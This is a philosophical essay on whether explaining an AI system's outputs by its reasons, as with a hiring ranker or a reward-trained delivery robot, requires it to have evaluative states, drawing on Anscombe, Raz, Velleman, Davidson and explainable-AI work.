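# Whether explaining an AI system's actions by its reasons requires it to have evaluative states

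## What a reasons explanation says about an agent

"The hiring system left April off the shortlist because people with her qualifications soon move on to better jobs." People explain the decisions of software that ranks applicants or scores borrowers this way, though they normally use such explanations for each other. If a human recruiter had made the decision, the sentence would give the recruiter's reason, the consideration they acted on, and so convey something of how they saw the choice. Philosophers call this a reasons explanation. Philosophy of action and explainable AI, the field that develops methods for making AI outputs understandable, both bear on whether anyone can truthfully give such an explanation for an AI system, and whether giving one implies that the system in some sense evaluates what it does.

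Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, imagine a human resources manager, Herbert, who reviews the ten best applications for a management post and puts an applicant named April in his top three. She has more relevant experience than most, excellent grades from Yale, a useful foreign language and some work abroad. The company's software also puts her in the top ten, but not among the three it recommends keeping, and Herbert cannot tell why. The software may have found a pattern he missed, that people with this combination of strengths tend to leave quickly. Or it may be biased against Black women like April.

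Herbert cannot tell from the grammar of a "because" sentence what kind of explanation it gives. *Reasons and 'because'* (Freitag, 2024) compares two sentences. Mary can say that she is going to London because John is there, or that she is going because certain of her neurons have fired. The construction is the same, but with the first sentence she gives her reason and with the second she reports a cause. Both can be true at once. A complete account of the arithmetic behind April's rank therefore would not by itself show that the system had no reason, just as an account of Mary's neurons would not show that she had none.

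### Three senses of "reason"

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes three kinds of reason. One is a normative reason, which is a fact that counts for or against an action. The fact that a tax on sugary drinks will reduce child obesity is a reason for a finance minister to introduce one, even if it never occurs to her.

A motivating reason is the consideration for which an agent acts, whether or not it is true or a good reason. Othello's reason for killing Desdemona is that she has been unfaithful, although she has not been, and infidelity would not be a good reason for murder even if she had been.

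An explanatory reason is any fact that explains why something happened, including facts the agent never considered. *Do Robots Act for Reasons?* (Sandis 2021) gives the example of a man who misses a lecture because he overslept. Oversleeping explains his absence, but it was not a consideration he acted on. It can become one later, if he sees his doctor because he keeps oversleeping.

Fogal's *Deflationary Pluralism about Motivating Reasons* supplies wordings that separate the three readings of the sentence about April. "The fact that such people leave is a reason why the system ranked her low" is explanatory, and commits the speaker only to the claim that the fact made a difference somewhere along the way. "The system's reason for ranking her low was that such people leave" is motivating. "The fact that such people leave is a reason to rank her low" is normative and isn't about the system,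 so it could be true even if the software had drawn names at random. If the pattern turned out to be an accident of old records, the normative claim would be false, but the motivating claim might still be true, just as Othello still had his reason for killing Desdemona although she was innocent.

The number of things that went into April's rank does not rule out the motivating reading, because people also cite only one or two considerations out of many. On Fogal's account, the considerations they cite represent a larger body of information, which is what actually explains what they do.

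### What hangs on the difference

Suppose April's rank came from a scanning error that dropped a page of her CV. That error is a cause, and Herbert's remedy is to correct it and run the ranking again. If the system marked her down for the reason that people like her leave, he has more options. He can dispute that reason and ask whether the pattern holds for management posts, or he can accept it and still decide that her experience outweighs it.

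When the agent is a person, others can also hold the reason against him. If Herbert himself had turned April down for being a Black woman, she could rightly resent it and demand that he own up. A person's reason also affects whether he deserves credit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes a case from the philosopher Julia Markovits in which someone runs into a burning house to help a child escape, but does it for the praise and reward. The rescuer does the right thing but deserves no praise, because of his reason for doing it.

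Herbert can weigh the staff turnover pattern whether or not it was the system's reason for the low rank, since it bears on his decision either way. For many purposes that is enough. But if the pattern was the system's reason, he also gains something like a second opinion, because the rank then reflects an assessment of how heavily the pattern counts against April's strengths, which he can compare with his own. If the pattern was only a cause, he may still trust the rank on its record, as he trusts a thermometer, but it contains no assessment for him to dispute.

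In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) argue that people affected by automated decisions should ask for a justification, which requires only normative reasons, rather than for the motivating reason. They describe John, who gives blood to find out whether he has a blood-borne disease. His reason explains his action but doesn't justify it, since a test at his doctor's would have told him the same thing without putting anyone at risk. They also compare an appeal judge, who reviews the grounds the trial judge gave but not the trial judge's motives. They allow an exception for a trial judge who took a bribe, and discrimination looks like a similar exception. If April was left out because of her race, a good case for leaving her out that somebody assembled afterwards would not answer her complaint.

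So the motivating reading still matters, and mistakes about it in either direction do harm. Taylor, in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, observes that what makes people want explanations of automated decisions often calls for information about reasons, which such systems may be unable to supply. Refusing the word "reason" where it fits would needlessly leave that demand unmet. Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, worries that talking about a model's reasons when it has none creates false expectations and may lead users to rely on the model too much.

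### The argument in four steps

Sandis asks whether robots can act in light of considerations that they take to favour what they do, a question that covers most of the dispute.

1. A reasons explanation of an action cites the agent's motivating reason for it.
2. A motivating reason counts in favour of the action in the agent's eyes.
3. A consideration can count in favour of an action in an agent's eyes only if the agent is in an evaluative state: a state that presents something as good or bad, or as counting for or against an action.
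4. This system lacks any such state. (Or: this system has one.)

If the last step says that the system "lacks" evaluative states, it follows that nobody can give a reasons explanation of anything the system does, and the sentence about April reports a cause at best. If it says that the system "has" them, it doesn't follow that any particular reasons explanation is correct, because the state must also concern the consideration that the explanation cites and must have led to the action. A woman may see two reasons for vacuuming early in the morning, that she will have no time later and that the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour, and yet act on only one of them. The same could be true of a machine that has evaluative states.

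The phrase "evaluative state" covers a range of states. A favouring judgement, in which the agent judges that the consideration counts in favour of the action, is at the demanding end. Much of the disagreement is about how much less would be enough for a reasons explanation.

Step one is close to a definition, and few philosophers dispute it. They disagree about whether Mary's reason is John's being in London or, as Freitag holds, her belief that he is there, but the argument can be made on either view. Step two divides philosophers of action. In 2017 the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* still defined a motivating reason as one that, in the agent's eyes, counts in favour of acting. The 2024 revision presents this idea as an influential view with opponents, including Kieran Setiya.

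Baum and colleagues keep the wording of step two but in effect deny step three. They interpret "favouring in the agent's eyes" functionally, without requiring awareness. On their reading, information is a system's motivating reason if it plays a certain role in determining the output, even if no separate act of evaluation accompanies it.

Graff accepts that a reasons explanation requires an evaluative state but challenges step four, because he finds it unclear how the states of an opaque model could ground the normative attitudes that motivating reasons involve. Babic and colleagues object to methods for explaining a model after the fact, which they say are supposed to provide motivating reasons but fail to do so. They note that this objection does not depend on whether machines have attitudes. In *The Reasons of AI Systems*, Schmidt, Baum and colleagues hold, against Graff, that it can be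 fitting to explain a system's outputs by the system's own practical reasons. They start from the premise that people use AI systems because these work so well for them.

### A delivery robot and some terms from machine learning

In April's case, software recommends and a human decides. Suppose instead that a robot chooses its own route when carrying parcels from a depot to an office building. The short route crosses a courtyard that fills with people at lunchtime, and the long one follows an empty service road. One day at noon the robot takes the service road, and a bystander says it did so because the courtyard was crowded. The robot's behavior resulted from training by reward, and no engineer wrote an instruction to avoid crowds.

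Suppose that both machines run on neural networks. Cappelen and Dever (2021) illustrate how these work in *Making AI Intelligible* with SmartCredit, an imaginary program that gives a mortgage applicant called Lucie a credit score of 550 on a scale from 1 to 1,000. A neural network has many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit does some arithmetic on a list of numbers and passes the result to the next layer over connections of differing strength, or weight. SmartCredit has ten layers of 128 units and about 150,000 connections. It takes in some 100,000 numbers about Lucie and outputs her score.

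The programmers train the network by running it on millions of old cases and measuring how far its scores are from those human assessors gave. After each round, the program automatically makes small changes to the weights to reduce the error. The bank can show Lucie every step of the resulting calculation without helping her understand whether her low income or her late card payments lowered her score.

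The robot's engineers had no examples of correct actions to train it on, so after each trial run a program calculated a reward, a number that went up for each delivered parcel and down for every minute spent and every collision. Training adjusted the weights to make actions that led to high reward more likely and other actions less likely. The result is a policy, the learned rule that turns the robot's sensor readings into movements.

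Step four requires distinguishing reward from policy, which are easy to confuse. Reward is used to train the robot. Once trained, the robot runs on its policy and can deliver parcels for years without anyone computing a reward. So the fact that reward shaped the robot does not by itself show that anything inside it rates one route as better than the other.

"Feature" has two meanings. An input feature is one item of a network's input, such as Lucie's income or April's years of experience. An internal feature is a pattern of activity inside the network that represents something, such as a crowd ahead, and that researchers can measure or alter.

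An interpretability method is a technique for finding out what an output depended on. Babic and colleagues mention a common division between mechanistic methods, which try to uncover a system's internal structure, and non-mechanistic methods, which track how its outputs vary with its inputs. A non-mechanistic method might give Herbert a number for how much each input feature contributed to April's rank. An engineer using a mechanistic method might find the pattern in the robot's network that becomes active when the courtyard is full. In either case, someone still has to decide whether the finding should be called the system's reason.

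### The order of the decisions

Anyone deciding whether an AI system acted for a reason should settle the standard before looking at the evidence, because the same measurement can meet one standard and fail another. They should first decide whether an agent must judge its reason to be a good one. If so, they will need evidence that the system made such a judgement. Otherwise they still have to choose another requirement, because if a reason only had to affect the output, a scanning error that did so would count as one of the system's reasons.

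Once the standard is set, the next question is whether the system meets it. This depends on whether training left a machine like the robot with anything that evaluates, or, for a language model (a neural network trained to continue text), whether some internal state functions as an evaluation. Only after that is it worth asking whether the system acted on a particular consideration, and the answer depends on how far the available evidence can be trusted. That evidence may be a feature attribution, which is the list of numbers that Herbert might receive, or a finding about internal features. A language model can also state in plain words why it did something, but the accuracy of that statement needs to be checked separately.

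## Must the agent judge its reason to be a good one?

Elizabeth Anscombe, whose book *Intention* (1957) shaped most later work on acting for reasons, imagines a man who says he wants a saucer of mud. When people ask what he wants it for, he says he just wants it. A patient listener would try to find out what he sees in it, asking whether the mud symbolises something or whether he would like to have one thing of his own. If he says no to every suggestion, the listener will stop understanding what he means by "want".

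The man has not given what Anscombe calls a desirability characterisation, a description of the mud that shows what he finds desirable about it. "It would be mine" might do, and nobody would need to go on asking what is good about it. His answer could also contain a mistake and still make sense. *On Desiring the Desirable* (2009) quotes Anscombe's view that a person must see what he wants "under the aspect of some good", and that this must be a real form of good even if the thing he wants doesn't have it. A man who wants mud because he thinks it will cure his arthritis is wrong about mud, but relief from pain is a good, so his listeners understand him.

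Warren Quinn described a man whose behaviour is orderly but makes no sense. Whenever he sees a radio that is off, he turns it on. He doesn't want to hear music or news, and silence doesn't bother him. He is just in a state that disposes him to turn radios on. Quinn concluded that this state gives the man no reason to do so, and he used the case against theories on which desires are only dispositions of this kind but still give people reasons. His conclusion was about normative reasons, but the case also bears on motivating reasons. The man notices that a radio is off, and this guides his action. Yet it sounds wrong to say "his reason for turning it on was that it was off", because that describes what prompted him to act but not how he saw the choice.

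### The argument from intelligibility

Anscombe and Quinn both rely on a link between having a reason and making sense. Boswell describes it as a deep connection between acting for a reason, in a full-blooded sense, and the action's being intelligible to the person who does it. Boswell allows that someone driven by unconscious beliefs may have motivating reasons in a thinner sense. But if he has no positive answer when people ask him why he did it, he had no reason in the full-blooded sense. From that connection one can argue for a favouring judgement:

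1. If someone acts for a reason, the action makes sense from their own point of view.
2. An action makes sense from someone's own point of view only if they see something that counts in favour of it. Knowing what caused it is not enough.
3. What they see as counting in favour must be the very consideration for which they act.
4. To see a consideration as counting in favour of an action is to judge that it does.
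5. So someone acts for a reason only if they judge that it counts in favour of the action.

Quinn's case supports the claim that knowing the cause isn't enough. The man could learn the whole neurology of his condition and explain what makes him reach for the switch, and still see no point in doing it.

The third premise is needed because people can see a reason and not act on it, like the woman with two reasons for vacuuming early. Singh, in *Acting and Believing Under the Guise of Normative Reasons*, gives the similar example of Jordy, who knows that helping others counts in favour of volunteering at a charity but volunteers only to impress someone he is attracted to. Singh therefore holds that to act for a reason, an agent must represent the consideration as a normative reason for the action, and that representation must explain the action in the right way, by making it intelligible.

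Singh has only a slight kind of intelligibility in mind. Someone might believe that the moon is made of cheese for the reason that Trump is president. Nobody else can see the connection, but if this person takes Trump's presidency to support the belief, there is at least something to criticise as irrational. When a person doesn't take one thing to support another, as with a reflex, there is nothing to criticise in this way.

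People don't state their favouring judgements when they give their reasons. As Freitag argues, Mary's "because John is there" doesn't assert that his being there counts in favour of her trip to London. The argument therefore has to rest on what it takes for her answer to make sense, rather than on what the answer states.

Raz (2008), in *On the Guise of the Good*, defends the older and more famous form of the requirement. The guise of the good is the thesis that people who act intentionally do so because they believe there is some good in what they do. Raz starts from the observation that people who act intentionally know what they are doing. This knowledge alone doesn't make an action intentional, since people can also know that they are slipping on ice. When people act intentionally, their beliefs about the action also lead them to do it and guide them until it is done. Raz thinks this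 shows that they approve of the action in light of those beliefs, and that people approve of what they take to have value.

Raz illustrates the point with three explanations of why Jill killed Jim: she was jealous of him, she was seized by a sudden rage, or she wanted to inherit his money. All three may be true. But jealousy and rage could equally explain how she lost control and killed him by accident. Only the inheritance explains why she decided to kill him when she could have resisted the urge. She can also weigh the inheritance against other considerations. In a variant where the victim is her uncle, Raz notes that learning she would never sleep again after the killing would make her hesitate, whether or not it stopped her. She could not weigh drink against lost sleep in this way, even though drink might also have made her kill him.

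### How little the judgement has to contain

Defenders of the requirement that an agent judge its reason to be a good one have weakened it considerably, so it applies to more than earnest people who think hard about what is best. Several familiar counterexamples fail for this reason.

The agent need only see something in favour of the action. Someone who takes another drink while convinced that they shouldn't still acts on the pleasure they expect from it. The good also needn't be moral. The encyclopedia entry *Guise of the Good* points out that psychopaths and amoralists are not counterexamples to the thesis, since they can be moved by what they think good without caring whether it is morally good. Singh treats the emperor Caligula the same way, since he may know that his victims' pain is no moral reason to torture them and still see it as a reason of some other kind.

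The agent's judgement does not have to be correct either, and Othello's was not. Singh describes a hiker, Koah, who meets a mountain lion, knows that mountain lions are dangerous, and decides on that basis to fight it. The danger is actually a reason not to fight.

People also don't have to describe their reasons in terms of value. Raz imagines a miner who votes against closing his colliery, though he has no hope of saving it, and gives his reason as "Just principles." The miner would deny that his vote does any good, but he thinks his principles require it, and philosophers who discuss the guise of the good count that as a way for an action to have value. Raz's harder case is Johnny, a grown man in the bath who says he is a fish and slaps the water because that's what fish do. Johnny is puzzled by the suggestion that this had any value, but Raz insists that Johnny believes it did, presumably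 because it was fun.

Raz admits that here the thesis itself is the main evidence for the belief. He compares this to inferring "his brother is unmarried" from "his brother is a bachelor", which nobody would ask to have confirmed separately. But he adds two conditions: there must be a plausible belief to attribute to the person, and there must be no rival explanation of what they did. Play-acting meets both conditions, but the case of a kleptomaniac who steals a tin of gherkins from a supermarket does not, because her condition explains the theft better than any belief about gherkins would.

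Raz counts the kleptomaniac as a real exception, along with people who act on a hypnotist's suggestion, kick the furniture in anger or stroke their hair while thinking. He argues that these actions all involve reduced control or attention, and so are only partly intentional. He also narrows the thesis to what people do with an independent intention, meaning one they could have without yet acting on it, such as the intention to fly to New York next week. A man who bombs an airliner to destroy some documents, knowing that everyone on board will die, kills the passengers intentionally. He sees a reason to destroy the documents but none to kill the passengers, and the narrower thesis doesn't imply otherwise. In *Reasons*, Raz states the weaker claim that to act with an intention or purpose is to act, as things appear to one, for a reason.

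### Acting on what seems bad

In 1979 Michael Stocker argued that people can desire things they think bad, and want them because they are bad. Velleman takes up this argument in *The Guise of the Good* (1992), complaining that philosophers have described only one bland kind of agent and left out silly and satanic ones. In Milton's *Paradise Lost*, Satan resolves to make evil his good. Anscombe thought this made sense if he saw some good in it, such as the freedom of a will that refuses to submit. Velleman objects that her Satan is sappy, since he loves liberty and glory like everyone else.

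Velleman also explains why philosophers mistake desires for value judgements. Believing something, imagining it and assuming it for the sake of argument all involve regarding it as true. Belief counts as a judgement because people regulate it by evidence, with the aim of getting the truth right. Desire differs from belief in treating its object as something to be made true. It would be a value judgement only if people also regulated it with the aim of wanting what is really worth bringing about, and Velleman sees no sign that they do. They regulate it instead by whether its object seems attainable. People can wish for what seems impossible and be glad of what seems already done, but they cannot desire either. So on his view, a desire to bring something about is not a judgement that it is worth bringing about.

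This counts against anyone who infers the favouring judgement merely from the agent's having a desire. Velleman's example is Donald Davidson, who held that the natural expression of a desire is an evaluative sentence such as "it is desirable to improve the taste of the stew". The objection does not apply to Raz, because he takes no view on how intentions relate to desires.

Velleman's other case concerns reasons directly. A man in despair stays at home with the shades drawn and smashes crockery because he thinks it is worthless to do so. Velleman counts both the man's despair and this judgment among his reasons. The man isn't trying to feel better, which would seem ridiculous to him. If smashing things struck him as good, even for someone in his condition, he would make a point of not doing it.

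Raz's best reply would draw on a similar case. An accident outside Jamie's window has left people horribly injured. He goes to look, though he can't help them and knows the sight will sicken him. He says there is nothing good in looking. But he could have stayed away, and Raz thinks he looks to get rid of the urge and perhaps for a pleasure he would rather not admit to. His disapproval keeps him from being honest with himself. This explanation is believable for Jamie but much less so for the man with the crockery, who has thought about whether smashing things brings relief and has ruled out relief as his motive.

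A better reply is that the agent must see a reason for its action but needn't see the action as good. Gregory distinguishes the guise of the good, on which people desire to do only what they believe to be good in some way, from the guise of reasons, on which they desire to do only what they believe they have normative reason to do. He notes that Velleman, who rejects the first, seems to accept something like the second. Velleman's text supports this, since he says that the man in despair cares about doing what makes sense and couldn't act for reasons if he didn't. Smashing plates makes sense to the man in light of his despair, so he sees something as counting in favour of it, although he doesn't see it as good.

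Raz would resist the separation because he thinks people tell reasons apart by the good that acting on them does. Suppose Ben jumps because it is the only way to save his life. To treat this as a reason, he must be able to distinguish his situation from one in which captors are waiting to torture and kill him if he jumps, where saving his life for the moment would be no reason to jump. Raz thinks this takes some grasp of value. He may be right, but then the man in despair, who has a reason and denies that there is any good in it, would be confused about his own concepts. Nothing in Velleman's description suggests that he is, and Singh's version of the requirement doesn't imply it, since it mentions only normative reasons.

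### Knowing why without approving

Kieran Setiya accepts that people act intentionally for reasons but denies that they must see those reasons as counting in favour of anything. As Raz reports his view, someone who can explain what they are doing and why is already acting for a reason, and need not also believe that the reason is a good one. According to Wright (2020), Setiya concludes that if intentional action is action for a reason, the guise of the good is false.

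This is an objection to the second premise of the intelligibility argument, and Raz answers it with the example of Jill. She might believe all three explanations of the killing, including the one about jealousy. If being able to explain the killing by something were enough to make it her reason, her jealousy would be her reason as much as the inheritance was. Raz concludes that Setiya can't distinguish the considerations people act on from the forces that push them to act.

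On Setiya's account, the agent's belief about why they are acting also helps to move them, much as a desire would, so it differs from the belief of an onlooker who happens to be right about the cause. But Quinn's man could have such a belief too. He might think "I am turning this on because it is off", and the thought might help move his hand to the switch. If the case shows that something is missing, adding this belief doesn't supply it. Someone who thinks the man does have a reason, though a very odd one, will side with Setiya, and it is hard to see what further argument would change their mind. Wright replies instead that people stand in an inherently normative relation to their own prospective actions. When someone is deciding whether to do something, a prediction that they will do it doesn't answer their question.

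Some people also reject their own reasons. Luke goes downstairs yet again to check that his front door is locked, because he might have forgotten to lock it on the previous trip. He knows this is irrational and says the chance that he forgot doesn't count in favour of going down. Singh argues that either Luke represents that remote chance as a reason on some level, though an outweighed one, or a compulsion is driving him and he isn't acting for a reason at all. Both descriptions fit real people, but Singh gives no independent way to tell which fits Luke, so a defender can always pick whichever one saves the theory. Raz's comparison with rival explanations helps somewhat. If Luke stays in bed once his wife tells him she has just checked, he seems to be responding to the chance that the door is unlocked, but if he goes down regardless, compulsion explains it better.

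### Huckleberry Finn

In Mark Twain's novel, Huck travels down the Mississippi with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck has absorbed the morality of the slave states and believes he is helping to steal Jim from his owner. He sets out to turn Jim in. When two men looking for runaways give him the chance, he finds he can't do it, and he lies to protect Jim. Afterwards he thinks he has behaved badly and blames weakness.

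Nomy Arpaly argues that Huck deserves credit. On the raft, he has come to see Jim as a person like himself, and he responds to this when he lies, although he wouldn't call it a reason. If she is right, Huck lied for a good reason while judging that he ought not to lie.

Singh replies that cases of this kind are compatible with the guise of normative reasons. Huck judges that, all things considered, he should hand Jim over, but he can still see something in favour of protecting Jim, as a person on a diet can see something in favour of eating cake.

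The reply works if Huck does see something in favour of lying. On Arpaly's description, he never counts Jim's humanity as a reason to lie, even one outweighed by his duty, and if asked whether it was one, he might sincerely say no. Saying he *believes* it is one would contradict everything he says about himself. There is a better case for crediting him with a state that falls short of belief. Huck hesitates because of how Jim has treated him, so Jim's humanity competes with his duty in influencing what he does, even though he leaves it out of his moral reasoning.

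McAninch (2014), in *Acting for a Reason and Following a Principle*, describes Lilith, who drops an important project and rushes to the hospital when an old friend has an accident. When the friend wakes up and asks why she came, Lilith says she is only now realising how much the friendship matters to her. She acted for that reason before she had recognised it as one. So anyone who thinks that acting for a reason requires judging that it favours the action has to allow that people can make this judgement without knowing it.

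### Children and animals

Velleman argues against the view that desires are judgements of desirability by pointing out that a young child wants things long before anyone teaches it that some things are worth wanting. He asks how adults could teach the concept of desirability except by disciplining desires that the child already has. A similar argument applies to reasons. A two-year-old who drags a chair to the counter because the biscuits are up there seems to act for a reason, but she would not understand if asked whether the biscuits' location counts in favour of moving the chair.

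Hans-Johann Glock holds that animals can act for reasons, provided that reasons are facts about the world and not mental states. Maria Alvarez disagrees. Niederl's *Why did the chicken really cross the road?* starts from their dispute and identifies two conditions on motivating reasons in the literature: the consideration must appear to the agent to favour the action, and the agent must act in the light of it. The argument for Alvarez's view is that whatever favours an action is a fact, and facts have the structure of propositions, so an animal without propositional thought can't appreciate that anything favours an action. Being guided by a reason also looks too demanding for most animals.

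Niederl keeps both conditions and argues that animals can meet them. Reasons might be states of affairs, which are coarser than propositions, so a creature could register one without having a thought structured like a sentence. Niederl also cites work by Melis and Monsó, who argue that some animals respond to evidence that undermines other evidence. Suppose an ape heads for the left-hand box because it heard food rattle there, then discovers that the rattle came from somewhere else, and stops. The ape seems to have treated the noise as evidence that the box held food, and to have stopped doing so once it learned where the noise came from. If animals can do this with evidence about where food is, Niederl thinks they can probably do something similar with reasons for acting. Existing analyses of acting in the light of a reason amount to saying that the reason explains the action as the agent's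 own, so an animal that acts on what appears to favour its action meets that condition too.

Raz leaves animals out of his account because he believes that creatures without concepts act intentionally under very different conditions. He says that adults credit children with beliefs and concepts they only partly have, and that this is part of how children learn. Singh says that if small children and animals really act for reasons, "then of course they have this concept", meaning the concept of one thing's counting in favour of another. He thinks they can have it without having a word for it or being able to think about it in general terms.

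This is so far only an assertion, and if the only evidence that a creature has the concept is that it acts for reasons, the requirement excludes nothing. The ape suggests other possible evidence. A creature shows more than a fixed response to a cue if it stops treating something as support when it learns that the support has gone, and if it trades one consideration off against another, neither of which Quinn's man does. Singh's concept could therefore consist in abilities like these, which don't need language. But they are a long way from what most people would call a judgement, so the fourth premise of the intelligibility argument, that to see something as favouring an action is to judge that it does, looks false.

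### The regress

The objections so far depend on cases, which a determined defender can redescribe. Peter Railton's 2004 objection concerns the structure of the requirement. He directed it at Christine Korsgaard's view that people act for a reason only if they recognise it as a reason and this recognition motivates them. McAninch calls this requirement the guidance condition.

Korsgaard argues that to act rationally, an agent must put its desire and belief together itself, by recognising that the two give it a reason. Her example is a man who has been conditioned to put a coin in a pencil sharpener whenever he wants a drink. His desire and his belief that this is a pencil sharpener cause what he does, but he is plainly not acting rationally. She argues that someone conditioned to do the sensible thing instead would be no more rational, because their conditioning just happens to have been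 better.

McAninch works through Railton's objection using the example of someone who wants more satisfaction from work, believes a new job would bring it, and starts looking for one.

1. By the guidance condition, the desire and belief are this person's reason only if they also recognise them as a reason and this moves them to act.
2. The recognition either just happens to them or is something they are guided to by a further reason.
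3. If it just happens, then by Korsgaard's own standard it is blind conditioning, and adding it hasn't made them any more active than the man with the coin.
4. If a further reason guides them to it, then by the guidance condition they must recognise that reason as a reason too.
5. That second recognition faces the same choice, and so does every one after it.

Nobody can complete an endless series of recognitions, so if these assumptions were true, nobody would ever have acted for a reason. People do act for reasons, so at least one of the assumptions is false.

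Korsgaard saw the danger, and in later work she appeals to constitutive principles, which people follow in performing an activity at all. A house that lets in the rain fails by a standard that comes with being a house. Similarly, she argues, anyone who acts is thereby trying to take the means to their ends, and needs no further reason to follow that principle. The series of recognitions could therefore end with that principle.

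McAninch replies with a dilemma. If following the principle also requires recognising it as a reason, the series continues. Lewis Carroll made the parallel point about logic in 1895, that someone who must accept a further premise before drawing each conclusion will never draw one. If following the principle doesn't require recognition, people can be active and guided without it, and Korsgaard no longer has grounds for requiring it when they act for ordinary reasons.

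She could accept the difference and hold that recognition is necessary for acting on reasons but not for following principles. McAninch thinks her worry about luck rules this out. If a person's desire and belief might fit together by accident, their habit of recognising the right things as reasons might also be an accident, so either both need a safeguard or neither does.

In 2012 Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder made a related argument about deliberation. People deliberate for reasons, so if acting for a reason always required deliberation, deliberating would require earlier deliberation, and so on. The argument also applies to theories that require only past deliberation, or only deliberation that the person could have carried out. At some point people must respond to reasons without having deliberated about them, and if they can do that when they begin to deliberate, they can presumably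 do it elsewhere too.

So the requirement fails both in the version that makes deliberation necessary and in Korsgaard's version, on which recognition is what turns mere causation into the agent's own activity. A third version, on which the favouring judgement is a belief that people must always hold for a reason, faces a regress. Singh intends his account to cover beliefs as well as actions, so people would also have to represent something as a reason for that belief. If that representation were another belief held for a reason, they would need a further representation, and so on.

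A defender can stop the regress by dropping "always". A child who burns her hand takes the pain to count in favour of pulling away, and she doesn't base this on a further reason. Singh can easily say this, since he holds that the representation often falls short of belief. The regress doesn't start if people can be in such a state without a further reason. Raz's version also avoids the regress if he allows that some beliefs about value rest on no further reason.

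If a representation of this kind can simply arise in people, it can't be what puts them in control of their actions, and a defender can no longer argue for it on the grounds that it does. Railton accepts this cheerfully, writing that "a certain blindness enables us to see". He thinks a person is the whole organised system of their beliefs, desires and emotions, with no separate part that has to approve what the system does.

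Korsgaard required recognition partly so that people could be answerable for what they do, but McAninch argues that they can be answerable without it. In one example, Robert keeps putting off his annual check-up. He tells himself that he is busy, until his husband Sam points out that he is afraid of hearing that he has cancer. Robert sees that Sam is right and that this is a bad reason, and he makes the appointment. McAninch thinks Robert was answerable all along because he could disown his reason and change once he knew it. Frank has the same fear and also disowns it, but he still can't go. McAninch says that Frank acts for a reason but isn't answerable for it. On this view, answerable people must be able to respond once they find out why they acted, but they needn't have judged the reason to be a good one at the time.

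### The requirement that is left

The still-defensible version of the requirement is close to Singh's. When an agent acts with a purpose, a consideration is the agent's reason only if the agent represents it as counting in favour of the action and this representation explains the action by making sense of it. The agent need not believe that the consideration is a good reason. The representation can be unconscious or mistaken, and the agent need not have formed it for a reason.

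Anyone who accepts Boswell's thinner sense of a motivating reason, or Setiya's view of what it takes to explain oneself, need not accept even this. The case for it rests on the strong but not universal intuition that Quinn's man lacks something.

To meet this requirement, an agent of any kind would need four things. First, it would have to represent a relation between the consideration and the action, not just represent the consideration and then act. Quinn's man represents that the radio is off, but not any relation between that and turning it on. Second, the agent would have to be able to weigh one consideration against another, as Jill could weigh her sleep against the money. Third, it would have to be capable of being right about a consideration but wrong about what it supports, as Koah is when he correctly believes that the lion is dangerous. Fourth, the representation would have to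 produce the action, which Jordy's thought about helping others didn't do. None of this requires language or a brain, so a machine could meet or fail the requirement, as an animal could.

Singh says little about what makes a state represent one thing as counting in favour of another, except that the agent applies a simple concept of support. If a suitable pattern of responses is enough for having that concept, his requirement is very close to the view that an agent only has to treat a consideration the way a reason should be treated. If having the concept requires something more, he has not said what, and the ape and the two-year-old may lack it.

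## Choosing a weaker standard than judgement

In the 1963 paper that made belief and desire the usual terms for explaining action, Donald Davidson argued that an agent acts for a reason when two states together cause the action. One is a pro-attitude, meaning any favourable attitude towards actions of a certain kind, such as a desire, an urge, a moral view or a social convention that the agent has absorbed. The other is a belief that the action is of that kind. Davidson gave the example of a man who longs for years to drink a can of paint, and finally does it, without ever thinking it worthwhile. The man wants to drink paint and believes that the can contains paint, so he has a reason, and he needn't judge that it is a good one.

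Davidson also held that a reason explains an action only under a description. In his example, a man flips a switch because he wants the light on, and unknowingly alerts a prowler. He makes only one movement. His desire for light explains why he turned on the light, but it doesn't explain why he alerted the prowler. Similarly, if the robot took the service road because of the crowd, and the road runs past a school, it doesn't follow that the robot had a reason for passing the school.

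This account barely keeps the second step of the four-step argument. Davidson thought that whenever people act for a reason, there is something to be said for the action from their point of view, though he admitted that this justification was rather anaemic. The pro-attitude serves as the evaluative state, so someone can agree that a reasons explanation requires an evaluative state and still think that an ordinary want is enough.

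### The climber who lets go

The woman with two reasons for vacuuming early acted on only one of them. Davidson held that the reason she acted on is the one that caused her action. Ten years later he described a case that this explanation doesn't cover, and Brewer retells it. An exhausted climber is holding her partner on a rope and desperate to be rid of the weight. She suddenly realizes that she could do this by letting go. The thought unnerves her so much that her grip loosens, and he falls. Her desire and belief gave her a reason to let go, and they caused her hand to open, but she didn't drop him for that reason.

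Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. In Harry Frankfurt's version, a man at a party has to spill his drink to signal the start of a robbery, but when the time comes he is so nervous that his hand shakes and he spills it by accident.

Davidson therefore has to add that the belief and desire must cause the action in the right way, and philosophers still disagree about what the right way is. Brewer says that the climber's desire and belief make sense of letting go, but that this has nothing to do with why her hand opens. We can test this by asking whether an equally frightening thought that gave her no reason to let go would also have loosened her grip, and it probably would have. Frankfurt gave up looking for the right kind of cause and asked instead whether the agent guides the movement while it is happening. For example, a climber who is letting go on purpose can tighten her grip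 again if her partner finds a foothold.

Machines can have deviant causes too. Suppose that at noon the robot's crowd detector uses so much computing power that the route planner crashes, and the robot then follows a factory setting that happens to send it down the service road. The crowd causes the detour, and the detour saves time, but the bystander who cites the crowd as the robot's reason is wrong. An engineer could discover this by giving the processor another heavy task while the courtyard is empty. If the robot still takes the service road, the crowd probably matters only because it overloads the processor.

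Sandis applies the distinction between explanatory and motivating reasons to robots. A robot's programming is what he calls the structuring cause of its behaviour, and its surroundings provide the triggering cause. Together these may explain everything the robot does without revealing any consideration it acted on. But this doesn't rule out that it acted for a reason, just as the account of Mary's neurons didn't rule out that she did. Sandis assumes only that the reasons for which people act are at most some of the reasons why they act, so a full list of causes might include the robot's reasons too. Whether a robot trained by reward acts for reasons depends on what the training produced in it.

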